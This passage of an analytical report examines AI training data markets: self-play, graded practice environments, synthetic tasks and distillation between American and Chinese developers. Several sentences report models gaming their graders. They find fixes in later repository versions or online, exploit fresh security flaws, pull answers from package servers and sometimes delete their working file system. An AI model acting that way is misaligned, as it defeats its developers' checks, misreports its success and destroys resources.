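| Absolute Zero | Pretrained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters | The model | The Python interpreter |
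| Self-play SWE-RL | CWM-sft, 32 billion parameters | The model | Repositories with their tests and history |
| SWE-growth | Qwen3-Coder-30B | The model | 101 resolved issues with tests |
| SPADE | Qwen3 models of 4 to 30 billion parameters | The model | 15,000 documents for each type of environment |

Every language model in the table had already learned from human text. The other inputs are mostly public or easy to replace. A developer with a pretrained model and a copy of some open-source code can use these methods without anyone's permission.

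### Fields without a cheap grader

Mathematics and programming suit self-play because proof checkers and test suites can evaluate an answer with very little computation. A model can also fail thousands of times without hurting anyone.

Some business problems have the same advantage once someone has put them into equations. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a model that writes an optimisation problem in words, along with its equations and the code to solve it. The model then has to reconstruct the equations and code from the words alone. This could help a manager schedule machines, but not decide whether to close a factory.

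Most work in law, medicine and management is harder to score. A contract may never reach a court, a doctor cannot treat the same patient in several ways and compare the results, and a manager seldom learns what a rejected plan would have achieved. Law and medical exams have answer keys, but people wrote them, and they cover only part of the job. Brown (2026), a researcher at Prime Intellect, which sells training tools, makes a similar distinction in the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*. Brown treats mathematics, code and tool use as the easy cases and says that a research report or a refund request often has no clear best answer.

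One way around this is to let the model grade itself, rewarding an answer more when the model's other attempts reach the same result. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Survive or Collapse* on problems about the output of Python programs. They varied the reward and whether the interpreter first rejected programs that failed to run or gave inconsistent outputs.

| Reward for solving | Accuracy with the interpreter's check | Accuracy without it |
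|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 0.71 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Agreement with its own answers | 0.67 | 0.002 to 0.007 |

The untrained model scored about 0.14, so both rewards worked well with the check and collapsed without it. When ambiguous problems get into training, the model can earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. In a further test with the agreement reward, Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that should have failed the check, and the model's agreement with itself became a less reliable sign of correctness. At 40%, accuracy on the task collapsed. Agreement can therefore replace the answer key, but something still has to reject bad problems, and law has no equivalent of the Python interpreter to do that.

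Other researchers have tried to do without any outside check. In *G-Zero* (2026), a model writes a request and a hint, answers the request with and without the hint, and trains to prefer the answer that used it. This assumes that the hint improves the answer, although the same system wrote the hint. *J-Zero* (2026) develops a judge together with the models that set and solve the problems. DeepSeek's experience suggests caution. It found that models come to exploit learned graders as training goes on, and it used its preference graders only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

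Brown recommends having several models review finished work and turning the faults they find into checklists for cheaper grading. Another technique is to work backwards from a known result, for example by writing a question that a document answers and then making the model find the answer without being given the document. These techniques automate more of the grading, but Brown leaves the most important judgements about what counts as good work to people.

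### Skills and facts

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to replace pretraining text with self-play between two small models that started with random parameters. One wrote short programs, and the other learned to predict the programs' output. The first was rewarded more for output that built on what the second had recently been learning. Neither trained on any human text, though the team used some natural data to choose training settings. Even so, the second model became better at predicting real text, images and speech as computing power increased.

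To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues propose that a model's prediction error L depends on its size N and on two kinds of information:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_u stands for general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, and D_c for facts about the particular world that produced the data. The other letters are constants. Self-play can keep increasing D_u for as long as the developer pays for computing power, but D_c stays fixed, so the error from missing facts remains. The experiments used models with fewer than 25 million parameters, far too small to show whether the formula holds for frontier models. Cowsik and colleagues do not consider the method a replacement for natural data.

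Self-play can replace many of the practice problems and worked solutions that developers would otherwise need from people, provided that a program can check the answers. It cannot supply the facts that a model learns in pretraining, or a standard for judging work such as legal advice. Publishers gain little from the need for facts while developers keep the text they already have, although developers still need a source of new facts. The need for judgement favours experts who can assess work that no program can score. Developers already pay for such judgement and for ready-made training environments.

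## Have practice tasks and expert work become the scarce data?

Developers now pay large sums for practice tasks and expert work, and pay extra to keep them from rivals. That makes them the best candidates for a new chokepoint in training data. The case is weaker than the high prices make it look, though, because models have begun to write usable practice tasks themselves.

### What a developer buys

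Barber and Denain surveyed this market in January 2026 for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Their 18 sources worked at start-ups that sell environments, at frontier developers and at smaller AI laboratories. Developers buy simulated software, tasks to carry out in it, and graders that score the attempts, often all from one supplier.

The simulated software might be a code repository with the tools to run it, or an imitation of Airbnb, Excel or a Bloomberg financial terminal. A task is an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates, or building a table of revenue by region from raw figures. The grader compares the result with a correct answer or a reference solution. One imitation of an office program can serve hundreds of tasks, but a code repository often comes with only one, because setting up another repository takes little work.

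Engineers can build the software for practice tasks, but deciding what counts as good work takes someone who knows the job. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a market analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe how AI companies hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through firms such as Surge and Mercor. These experts devise tasks, write the expected solutions and set the scoring rules. When no test can settle whether the work is good, they may write a rubric, a list of criteria that a model uses to score each attempt. The model in training can practise against the same rubric thousands of times.

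Barber and Denain's sources cared most about whether a model could game the grader. A model asked to repair some code may find the repair in a later version of the same repository, or look up the solution online, and collect the reward without fixing anything. One founder said closing off such shortcuts takes many rounds of revision. Several sources also wanted tasks to be easy enough for a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts.

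### What 10,000 tasks cost

| Purchase | Price in Barber and Denain's survey |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a program like Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

At these prices, 10,000 tasks cost between $2 million and $20 million. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate from Mechanize, a start-up that sells programming tasks, that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing power for each task it trains on. That comes to $24 million for 10,000 tasks, more than the tasks themselves would cost even at the top of the usual range.

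Buyers therefore have good reason to care more about quality than price. A $200 task costs $2,600 once computing is included, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If all the expensive tasks work, the cheap ones are the better buy only if at least 59% of them work. Mechanize has an interest in making costly tasks look worthwhile, and if computing cost only $1,000 per task, the threshold would fall to 40%. But besides wasting computing power, a faulty task can teach a model to cheat, which raises the threshold.

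It is unclear from the interviews whether $2,000 is the non-exclusive price. If it is, exclusive rights to 10,000 such tasks would cost $80 million to $100 million, three to four times the computing bill.

Frontier developers can afford practice tasks and expert work. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Hovde (2025) estimates in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading AI company spends roughly $1 billion a year on firms that prepare training data. Barber and Denain compare such figures with the about $19 billion OpenAI expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

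Money doesn't guarantee good tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Contractors may secretly use a chatbot to do the work. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through several subcontractors, leaving the people who did the work with 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. The first 5% of the items were carefully made, and the other 95% were padding.

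Even well-known tasks can be faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found substantial faults in 59.4% of them, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). The same article describes Chinese developers testing a vendor's data by training with and without it, and blacklisting vendors whose data is very poor.

### Four firms and $500 million

*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) makes the fullest case that this market is a chokepoint. Dagher, a Yale law student writing for the law and national security site Lawfare, proposes that Washington ban sales to Chinese AI developers. He argues that the know-how sits in a few American firms because their customers keep coming back. A developer trains on a batch of tasks, finds out what its model still can't do, and orders more to fill the gap. Over the years, the supplier gains skills that a newcomer lacks. For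 one set of test tasks, Mercor hired 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, who each spent five to ten days building imaginary companies with files and working software.

To support this, Dagher reports that four American companies have more than 75% of the market, and that the six leading Chinese laboratories spend over $500 million a year with American data companies. If both figures are right, supply is concentrated, developers clearly want the data, and the US government has authority over the sellers.

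He attributes the market share only to "one industry count" and doesn't name the four companies or define the market. The figure is plausible for expert work as a whole, where the big firms have very large revenues. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. In the market for environments, by contrast, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 sellers in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees. These firms may account for little of the total revenue, but a developer turned away by one large vendor could still try them.

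The $500 million figure comes from a Forbes article of 5 August 2026. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* says that two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the number after hearing it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. This second-hand estimate covers all kinds of data labelling, and Forbes gave no separate figure for environments. Forbes also wrote "about" $500 million, while Dagher gives "over" $500 million.

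Other evidence suggests that the trade in the most advanced material is smaller. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories, which would be a little over $6 million if revenue was similar in both quarters. It also reports that AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, has at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Huxiu puts China's core budget for high-end training data at no more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), some of which goes to Chinese suppliers. Both estimates could be right if the $500 million includes a lot of simpler labelling.

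American companies do sell software environments to Chinese laboratories. In November 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, named nine American companies in connection with work for such laboratories. It said that data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold environments to Alibaba, but it did not establish that all nine had sold them. In the judgement of Kourabi and Patel, Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and its environments "played a huge part" in the gains of two of those developers' models.

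A result from Mercor bears more directly on what expert tasks are worth. Training on 1,928 tasks written by its specialists raised a large open-weight Qwen model's score on a separate set of 480 tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. At Epoch AI's prices, the 1,928 training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. However, Mercor was testing its own product, and it compared the trained model with the same model before training. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain a developer could get without Mercor, by using tasks written by a model.

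### How easily developers change suppliers

Scale AI used to be one of the largest contractors, with revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta then bought a large stake in it, and several other developers mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they requested. Surge, Mercor and others took up the work. Losing a major supplier was therefore only an inconvenience, at least for developers who could pay another American firm instead.

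Large buyers also try not to depend on any one vendor. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys environments from more than a dozen companies, probably to push prices down through competition. OpenAI is building its own team to manage human experts, which would let it stop paying the vendors' margins.

Mercor's accounts suggest that the vendors have limited power over their customers. Mercor gets 91% of its revenue from AI developers and passes about two-thirds of its total revenue to the experts it hires. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A company that controlled something its customers couldn't get elsewhere could normally charge well above its costs, but Mercor's competitors can hire the same experts.

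Chinese developers would find it harder to replace American suppliers, because China's own vendors are young. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher whom Dagher cites, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Investors are trying to change that. UniPat, less than a year old, was negotiating in September at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* reports that the company it describes had only $30 million in orders, which suggests that much of this investment rests on hope.

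### Tasks that models write

The best evidence against a chokepoint is *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the training report for an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek put into service in September. DeepSeek kept its post-training methods almost unchanged from the previous version and put its effort into programs that create tasks and environments automatically. The company attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training to the scale, variety and checkability of this synthetic material.

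To make programming tasks, DeepSeek starts with popular public code repositories and records of its employees and outside partners working with coding agents. A team of agents then turns each repository or record into a task.

1. One agent checks that the project runs, chooses a starting point, and plans a change along with the points on which to judge it.
2. Another prepares the software, writes the tests and the task description, and removes anything that would give away the solution.
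3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reads their attempts, looking for errors, mismatches between the description and the tests, and ways to cheat.
5. If the inspector finds a fault, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through the checks again.

To train its model for office work, DeepSeek builds imitations of the business software that appears in its users' records and recreates situations in which the model failed. It also trains the model to write tasks, rewarding it for those that are difficult and free of mistakes. This resembles self-play, but it starts from records of real work.

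DeepSeek's claim is limited because it compares better data with better algorithms, not with tasks from outside experts. Agents also still gamed their graders. During training, they exploited newly published security flaws, got answers from the servers that supply software packages, and sometimes deleted the file system they were working in.

Automation works best for programming because public repositories already contain tests. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that narrowed 450,000 proposed code changes to 21,336 usable tasks, a yield of under 5%. DeepSeek took 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for an earlier model, V3.2. Buying that many would have cost between $5 million and $49 million at the prices in Epoch AI's survey. Some environments are also free, such as those in the open collection run by Prime Intellect, which pays bounties to contributors.

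Tasks that involve customers and office tools are harder to collect, but a model can invent them. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a large Qwen model to invent a user with a job to do, the software tools for the job, and a deliberately vague request. A second model plays the user, who knows the missing details, and also generates the tools' replies. It keeps a list of earlier replies so that the same action always gets the same result. Lyu and colleagues made 15,096 tasks this way, using about 25,000 tokens each, or 380 million in total. If a million tokens cost $1, the set would cost less than $400, compared with at least $3 million from a vendor. After training on these tasks, models with 8 to 14 billion parameters scored higher than one with 32 billion on several tests of tool use.

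These were small students learning from a much stronger teacher, and a frontier developer has no such teacher. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, also relied on a gap in ability. Its agent reads a computer science paper, writes a question with a scoring rubric, and gives the question to a weak model with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion. It keeps the question only if the strong model scores at least 0.65, the weak one scores below 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.2. Otherwise it tries again from another angle. It needed 6.6 rounds on average per accepted question, and most of the rejected questions were too easy.

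Kulikov and colleagues then trained the weak model on 1,300 of these questions, and trained a copy on 1,300 that a model had written in a single pass. On a test of the harder questions, the untrained model scored 0.366, the copy 0.500 and the model trained on the selected questions 0.632. Kimi K2.6 wrote the questions and rubrics and also marked the answers, so part of the gain may come from learning to suit Kimi's marking. Kulikov and colleagues suggest that a single model could serve as both the weak and the strong solver, with more time or extra information in the strong role. A frontier developer would then not need a better model as a teacher, though the experiments used two different models.

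They also applied the method to law, where no program can check an answer. Ordinary prompting with public court opinions produced questions so hard that the weak model averaged 0.159 and often scored zero. Their agent adjusted the difficulty until the weak model averaged 0.283, which gives the training algorithm more successes to learn from. They didn't need to hire lawyers to write the rubrics, though a lawyer might disagree with them.

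### Science tasks and expert knowledge

DeepSeek's own results show where its approach falls short. The table compares the new model with its much larger predecessor V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.

| Test | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 62.7 | 67.5 | 74.0 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 54.8 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
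| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (includes specialist science) | 31.2 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |

V4.1-Flash matches or beats Opus 5 on everyday programming and office work, but trails it by more than 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. DeepSeek says the Terminal-Bench tasks need expert knowledge of a field. It also acknowledges that its model trails newer closed models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on the hardest tasks.

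The gap may mean that DeepSeek lacks tasks written by working scientists, or that a smaller model has learned fewer facts. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash scored 42.3 on a test of factual recall, well below V4-Pro's 55.2. But V4-Pro, with more facts, managed only 12.4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so knowledge alone isn't enough for a high score. Synthetic tasks didn't fail in science either, since V4.1-Flash scored more than four times as high as its direct predecessor, V4-Flash, which got 7.0. Opus 5 may owe its lead to bought expert tasks, a larger model or more computing power, and Anthropic doesn't publish enough to tell these explanations apart.

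DeepSeek also brought in more experts to define good pretraining text in their fields, and it now filters out machine-written text that only restates what the corpus already contains. This work takes judgement but far fewer hours than writing thousands of tasks.

### Records of people at work

DeepSeek's automated tasks began with records of what people did with its models, and companies that make popular software have far more of these records. Kourabi and Patel say such records let Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of programming tools, train competitive models without a frontier developer's resources. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, reports that OpenAI and xAI were interested in buying Cursor, which said its users produce exactly the kind of data AI companies pay for.

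Google may be in the strongest position, because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics is a bigger obstacle than technology to training on this usage data. Google has also made it harder for others to scrape Gmail and build an imitation of it.

Other developers have to buy such records. In China, a record of a user's activity sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440, and a record of a whole piece of work across several tools sells for around 10,000 yuan, or $1,500. These prices are close to the American prices for tasks. One founder whose AI application was already profitable asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends, and the friend suggested selling data instead of making products.

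Having many users doesn't always give a company enough training data. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, once needed less outside data than almost any other company. According to 虎嗅网's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), it has spent the past year and a half moving to large-scale data purchases, partly because training now depends more on private records of how people do their work, and watching videos produces few of these.

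Start-ups that have closed or been sold are another source. Mercor has been looking for them so that it can buy their code, Slack conversations, emails, shared files and Zoom recordings for up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026).

Records like these are easy to withhold, but many companies hold broadly similar ones, and a developer may not need any particular set. *KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, describes an agent that starts with a collection of documents and a few examples, searches the collection, and writes its own questions and answers from what it finds. Databricks trained a model on such questions about web pages and biomedical abstracts, and the model also got better at four other kinds of search, including one over Databricks' internal meeting notes and planning documents.

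Privacy law applies more readily to emails and chat logs than to tasks invented by a model, because emails and chat logs are full of personal data. In Europe, former employees of a bankrupt start-up could object to the use of their messages. Holding this material in one place is also risky. Hackers took about four terabytes of data from Mercor in 2026, which led to a class action and prompted Meta to suspend its work with the company.

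## Does distillation escape limits on data, or create a new one?

In distillation, a developer trains its own model, the student, on answers from a stronger model, the teacher. The developer can buy thousands of these answers by the token, for far less than specialists would charge. The student picks up some of what the teacher learned from books, newspapers and hired experts, and its developer doesn't need permission from any of those sources. However, only a handful of companies sell answers from the very best models, and they can turn customers away. In 2026 American companies tried hard to turn away Chinese developers, which gives some evidence of what a developer loses without a teacher.

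### What a student learns from

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then draws one. Suppose a teacher reads "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described in 2015, the student trains on all three numbers. The training program reduces

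L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Hinton and colleagues also flattened the teacher's probabilities, by dividing the scores behind them by a "temperature". At a temperature of 2, the numbers above become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, so the student learns more about which wrong answers are nearly right.

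Most developers now train on sampled answers instead. The teacher writes a reply, and the student learns to predict that text as if a person had written it. In the example, the student usually sees "Canberra" and learns nothing about Sydney. If it saw thousands of replies to the same prompt, Sydney would appear in about 8% of them, and the average loss would equal L. Sampling therefore trains the student towards the same probabilities, but with a lot of noise. Developers accept this because closed models are sold as a service that returns text, not the full list of probabilities. The American researcher Nathan Lambert makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and says that today's distillation is better described as synthetic data.

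A student model can learn more from a reasoning model's working than from its answers. If the reply to a competition problem is "204", the student has one number to imitate. The reasoning trace, the long working the model writes before it answers, shows the student how to try an approach, notice that it fails and go back. Closed developers mostly hide these traces, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation. In his mid-2026 post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that fine-tuning data would be very hard to train on without the traces.

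Lambert also notes that post-training has begun to rely on on-policy distillation, which goes back to using probabilities. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores each token by how likely it would have been to write that token itself, so the student gets corrections to its own mistakes. A developer can use its own larger model or an open-weight model as the teacher, because it can run either one and read the probabilities, but it can't do this properly with a closed model that returns only text.

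### Why a few thousand answers can help

In *O1 Replication Journey, Part 2* (2024), Zhen Huang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, into 10,750 training examples. An open mathematics model from Alibaba, fine-tuned on these examples, slightly outscored o1-preview, the version then on sale, on the AIME competition. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the lead means little, but matching o1-preview with so few examples was remarkable. Huang and colleagues warned, however, that a student trained this way is unlikely to surpass its teacher, and that laboratories might neglect the harder research that produced the teacher.

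Ten thousand examples are too few to teach a model mathematics, but they can teach a model that already knows it to work at length and check its work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes the main use of such data as a "cold start" for reinforcement learning, which cannot learn from a problem that the model always gets wrong. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, it will solve only about 8% of the problems at least once. If a few thousand good examples raise the success rate to 10%, that share rises to about 81%, and reinforcement learning can then take over.

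Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of text, roughly 0.03% of the text R1's starting model was trained on. The results depend on the size of the student model. Epoch AI compares R1 with four Qwen2.5 models trained on its answers, using AIME, an easier set of competition problems called MATH, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Model size here means the number of parameters a model uses at a time.

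| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student keeps nearly all of the teacher's score on MATH but loses 22 points on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25%. Small students seem to learn skill at a familiar kind of problem much more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch AI concludes, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can get a developer close to frontier ability with several times less computing power. It doubts that distillation can make up for having only a tenth of the computing power.

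### What the Americans allege

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which gave figures for three Chinese companies. Anthropic added Alibaba in June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a Washington think tank. In September Anthropic gave a much larger total, and three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), jointly warned about distillation by Chinese companies.

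| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Companies named | Scale alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | No figure reported |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million in about six weeks |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others | Nearly 200 million |
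| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens from several American models |

The Anthropic figures are the company's own counts of traffic it judged to be distillation, and SCSP cautions that nobody has checked them independently. Anthropic says the developers mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade work against a rubric, a kind of grading that developers otherwise pay experts to set up. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, and saw it move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

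The agencies go further than the companies, calling distillation the "critical core" of Chinese model development. They support this with lists of the American models that each company used. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of the twelve, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

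The agencies offer no explanation. The most likely one is that "R1" and "V3" stand for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, released V3.1 that August and V3.2 towards the end of the year, and could have used newer teachers for any of these. The list might also include every American model where someone noticed traffic from DeepSeek. Either way, the list can't show that the original R1, which caused the alarm, depended on those eight models. DeepSeek's admission that R1's pretraining text included some answers from OpenAI's models is better evidence, though it doesn't show how much those answers helped.

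The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They also say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counts only 37 days between the two releases, and Lambert thinks that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. According to the Taiwanese site yam News (2026), Moonshot denied in July that distillation explained K3's performance and credited original changes to the model's architecture. The agencies' account and Lambert's are compatible if Moonshot collected the data and fitted some of it into the last weeks of post-training. MiniMax's quick switch shows that collection can start within a day. Five weeks is too short for Fable 5 to have shaped K3's pretraining.

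China replies that distillation is standard practice in the industry. Its embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September China was threatening countermeasures if America tried to constrain Chinese models.

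The accusers agree that distillation is a normal technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) gives Google's Gemini Flash as an example. Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, describes the companies' complaint as breach of contract. Their terms of service forbid customers to use the models' answers to train competing models. Authors who never agreed to any terms with OpenAI may find this objection hypocritical, but a contract is easier to enforce against a customer than copyright is against a scraper, because the seller can close the customer's account.

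### How much the answers contribute

Toner told the Senate that there is strong evidence that Chinese developers use distillation, but that public information doesn't show how much it helps them. She thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and points out that nobody can copy a whole model this way. A developer that distills still needs its own pretraining, engineers and chips.

Lambert converted Anthropic's figures into tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion for MiniMax and Moonshot together. That is a lot compared with the 20 billion or so tokens of fine-tuning data used for Olmo 3, which he worked on. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but on the same assumption they come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, close to the amount that Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil R1. Both judgements can be right, because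 a few billion tokens can transform a model that has never learned to reason but may add little for DeepSeek, which already had a strong reasoning model and its own means of improving it.

Since February the argument has centered on reinforcement learning. A model learns much better from its own attempts than from another model's. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in this stage, so a student's developer still has to pay for it. When the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that distillation had moved into reinforcement learning and was becoming more important, Lambert answered that nobody could afford to use Fable on that scale and that the gain would be small. He thinks distillation matters most at the start of post-training, especially when a model enters a new field, such as the physics tested by CritPt, where American models are far ahead. The start is followed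 by a long process of filtering, more training and polishing, and he expects distillation to matter less as that process grows.

The Zyphra researcher agrees, and adds that Chinese developers could replace American models' answers with those of Chinese experts. In this account, American laboratories distil from people, by paying Surge or Mercor for worked solutions, while Chinese laboratories distil from American models because it is cheaper and easier. Zyphra prefers models to people for the same reason. The essay is a useful corrective, but its author has an interest in distillation from models continuing, just as Anthropic has an interest in stopping it.

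Benchmarks don't show whether distillation keeps a student model behind its teacher. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A company that had to wait for a teacher model would lag like this, but so would one that copied published ideas or had fewer chips. SCSP is alarmed about distillation, but it also says that the fact that the gap is closing doesn't show why.

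### GLM-5.5 is late

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Business Times on 26 November, offers the first evidence of what happens when a developer loses access to its teacher model. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but new American limits on computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

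Those limits come from a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that under the rule, anyone who supplies American chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if that centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training run of V3, which would take 750 chips around five months. V3 had less than a quarter of the 3 trillion parameters planned for GLM-5.5.

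Reuters described three delays, and they have different causes.

| Delay | Status in late November | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses November | Has happened | Partly the safeguards against distillation |
| GLM-5.5 slips from year-end into 2027 | Forecast | The chip rule |
| Moonshot's interval between major models grows from six months to a year or more | Forecast, if it loses all overseas computing | Loss of chips |

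Only the first of these is evidence about distillation. The rule had been in force for a week when Reuters published, and data centres already operating have 90 days to apply for a licence, so the rule can hardly explain why Z.ai missed a date in November. Moonshot's forecast concerns only chips. According to KIberblick, The Information reported that overseas Nvidia chips had been decisive for Kimi K3, and yam News cites another report by The Information that Moonshot has since cancelled a $150 million deal for computing power in Indonesia. Citing a doubled release interval as proof that blocking distillation works therefore mistakes the cause.

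The only remaining evidence that the safeguards delayed GLM-5.5 is one anonymous source, who said they were "partly" responsible. The delay could have other causes, since GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of its predecessor and Z.ai was short of computing power long before the rule. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. If the safeguards did cause the slip from November to the end of the year, they delayed the model by about a month. Meanwhile, on 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on its existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

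The two causes also affect each other. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, since a developer that buys a teacher's answers doesn't need chips to generate that text itself. If Z.ai loses the answers, it needs more chips, just when the rule makes them harder to rent. Anthropic argues for keeping both controls because training on distilled answers also takes advanced chips. It will now be very hard to tell how much each cause contributes to a Chinese delay. Clearer evidence would come from a company with plenty of chips but no access to American models, or from one that kept its access but lost its chips.

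Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic have become harder to distil (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, citing Reuters). So the safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic worked well enough to make Moonshot look elsewhere, but they did not stop it from distilling other companies' models.

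### Can anyone withhold a strong model?

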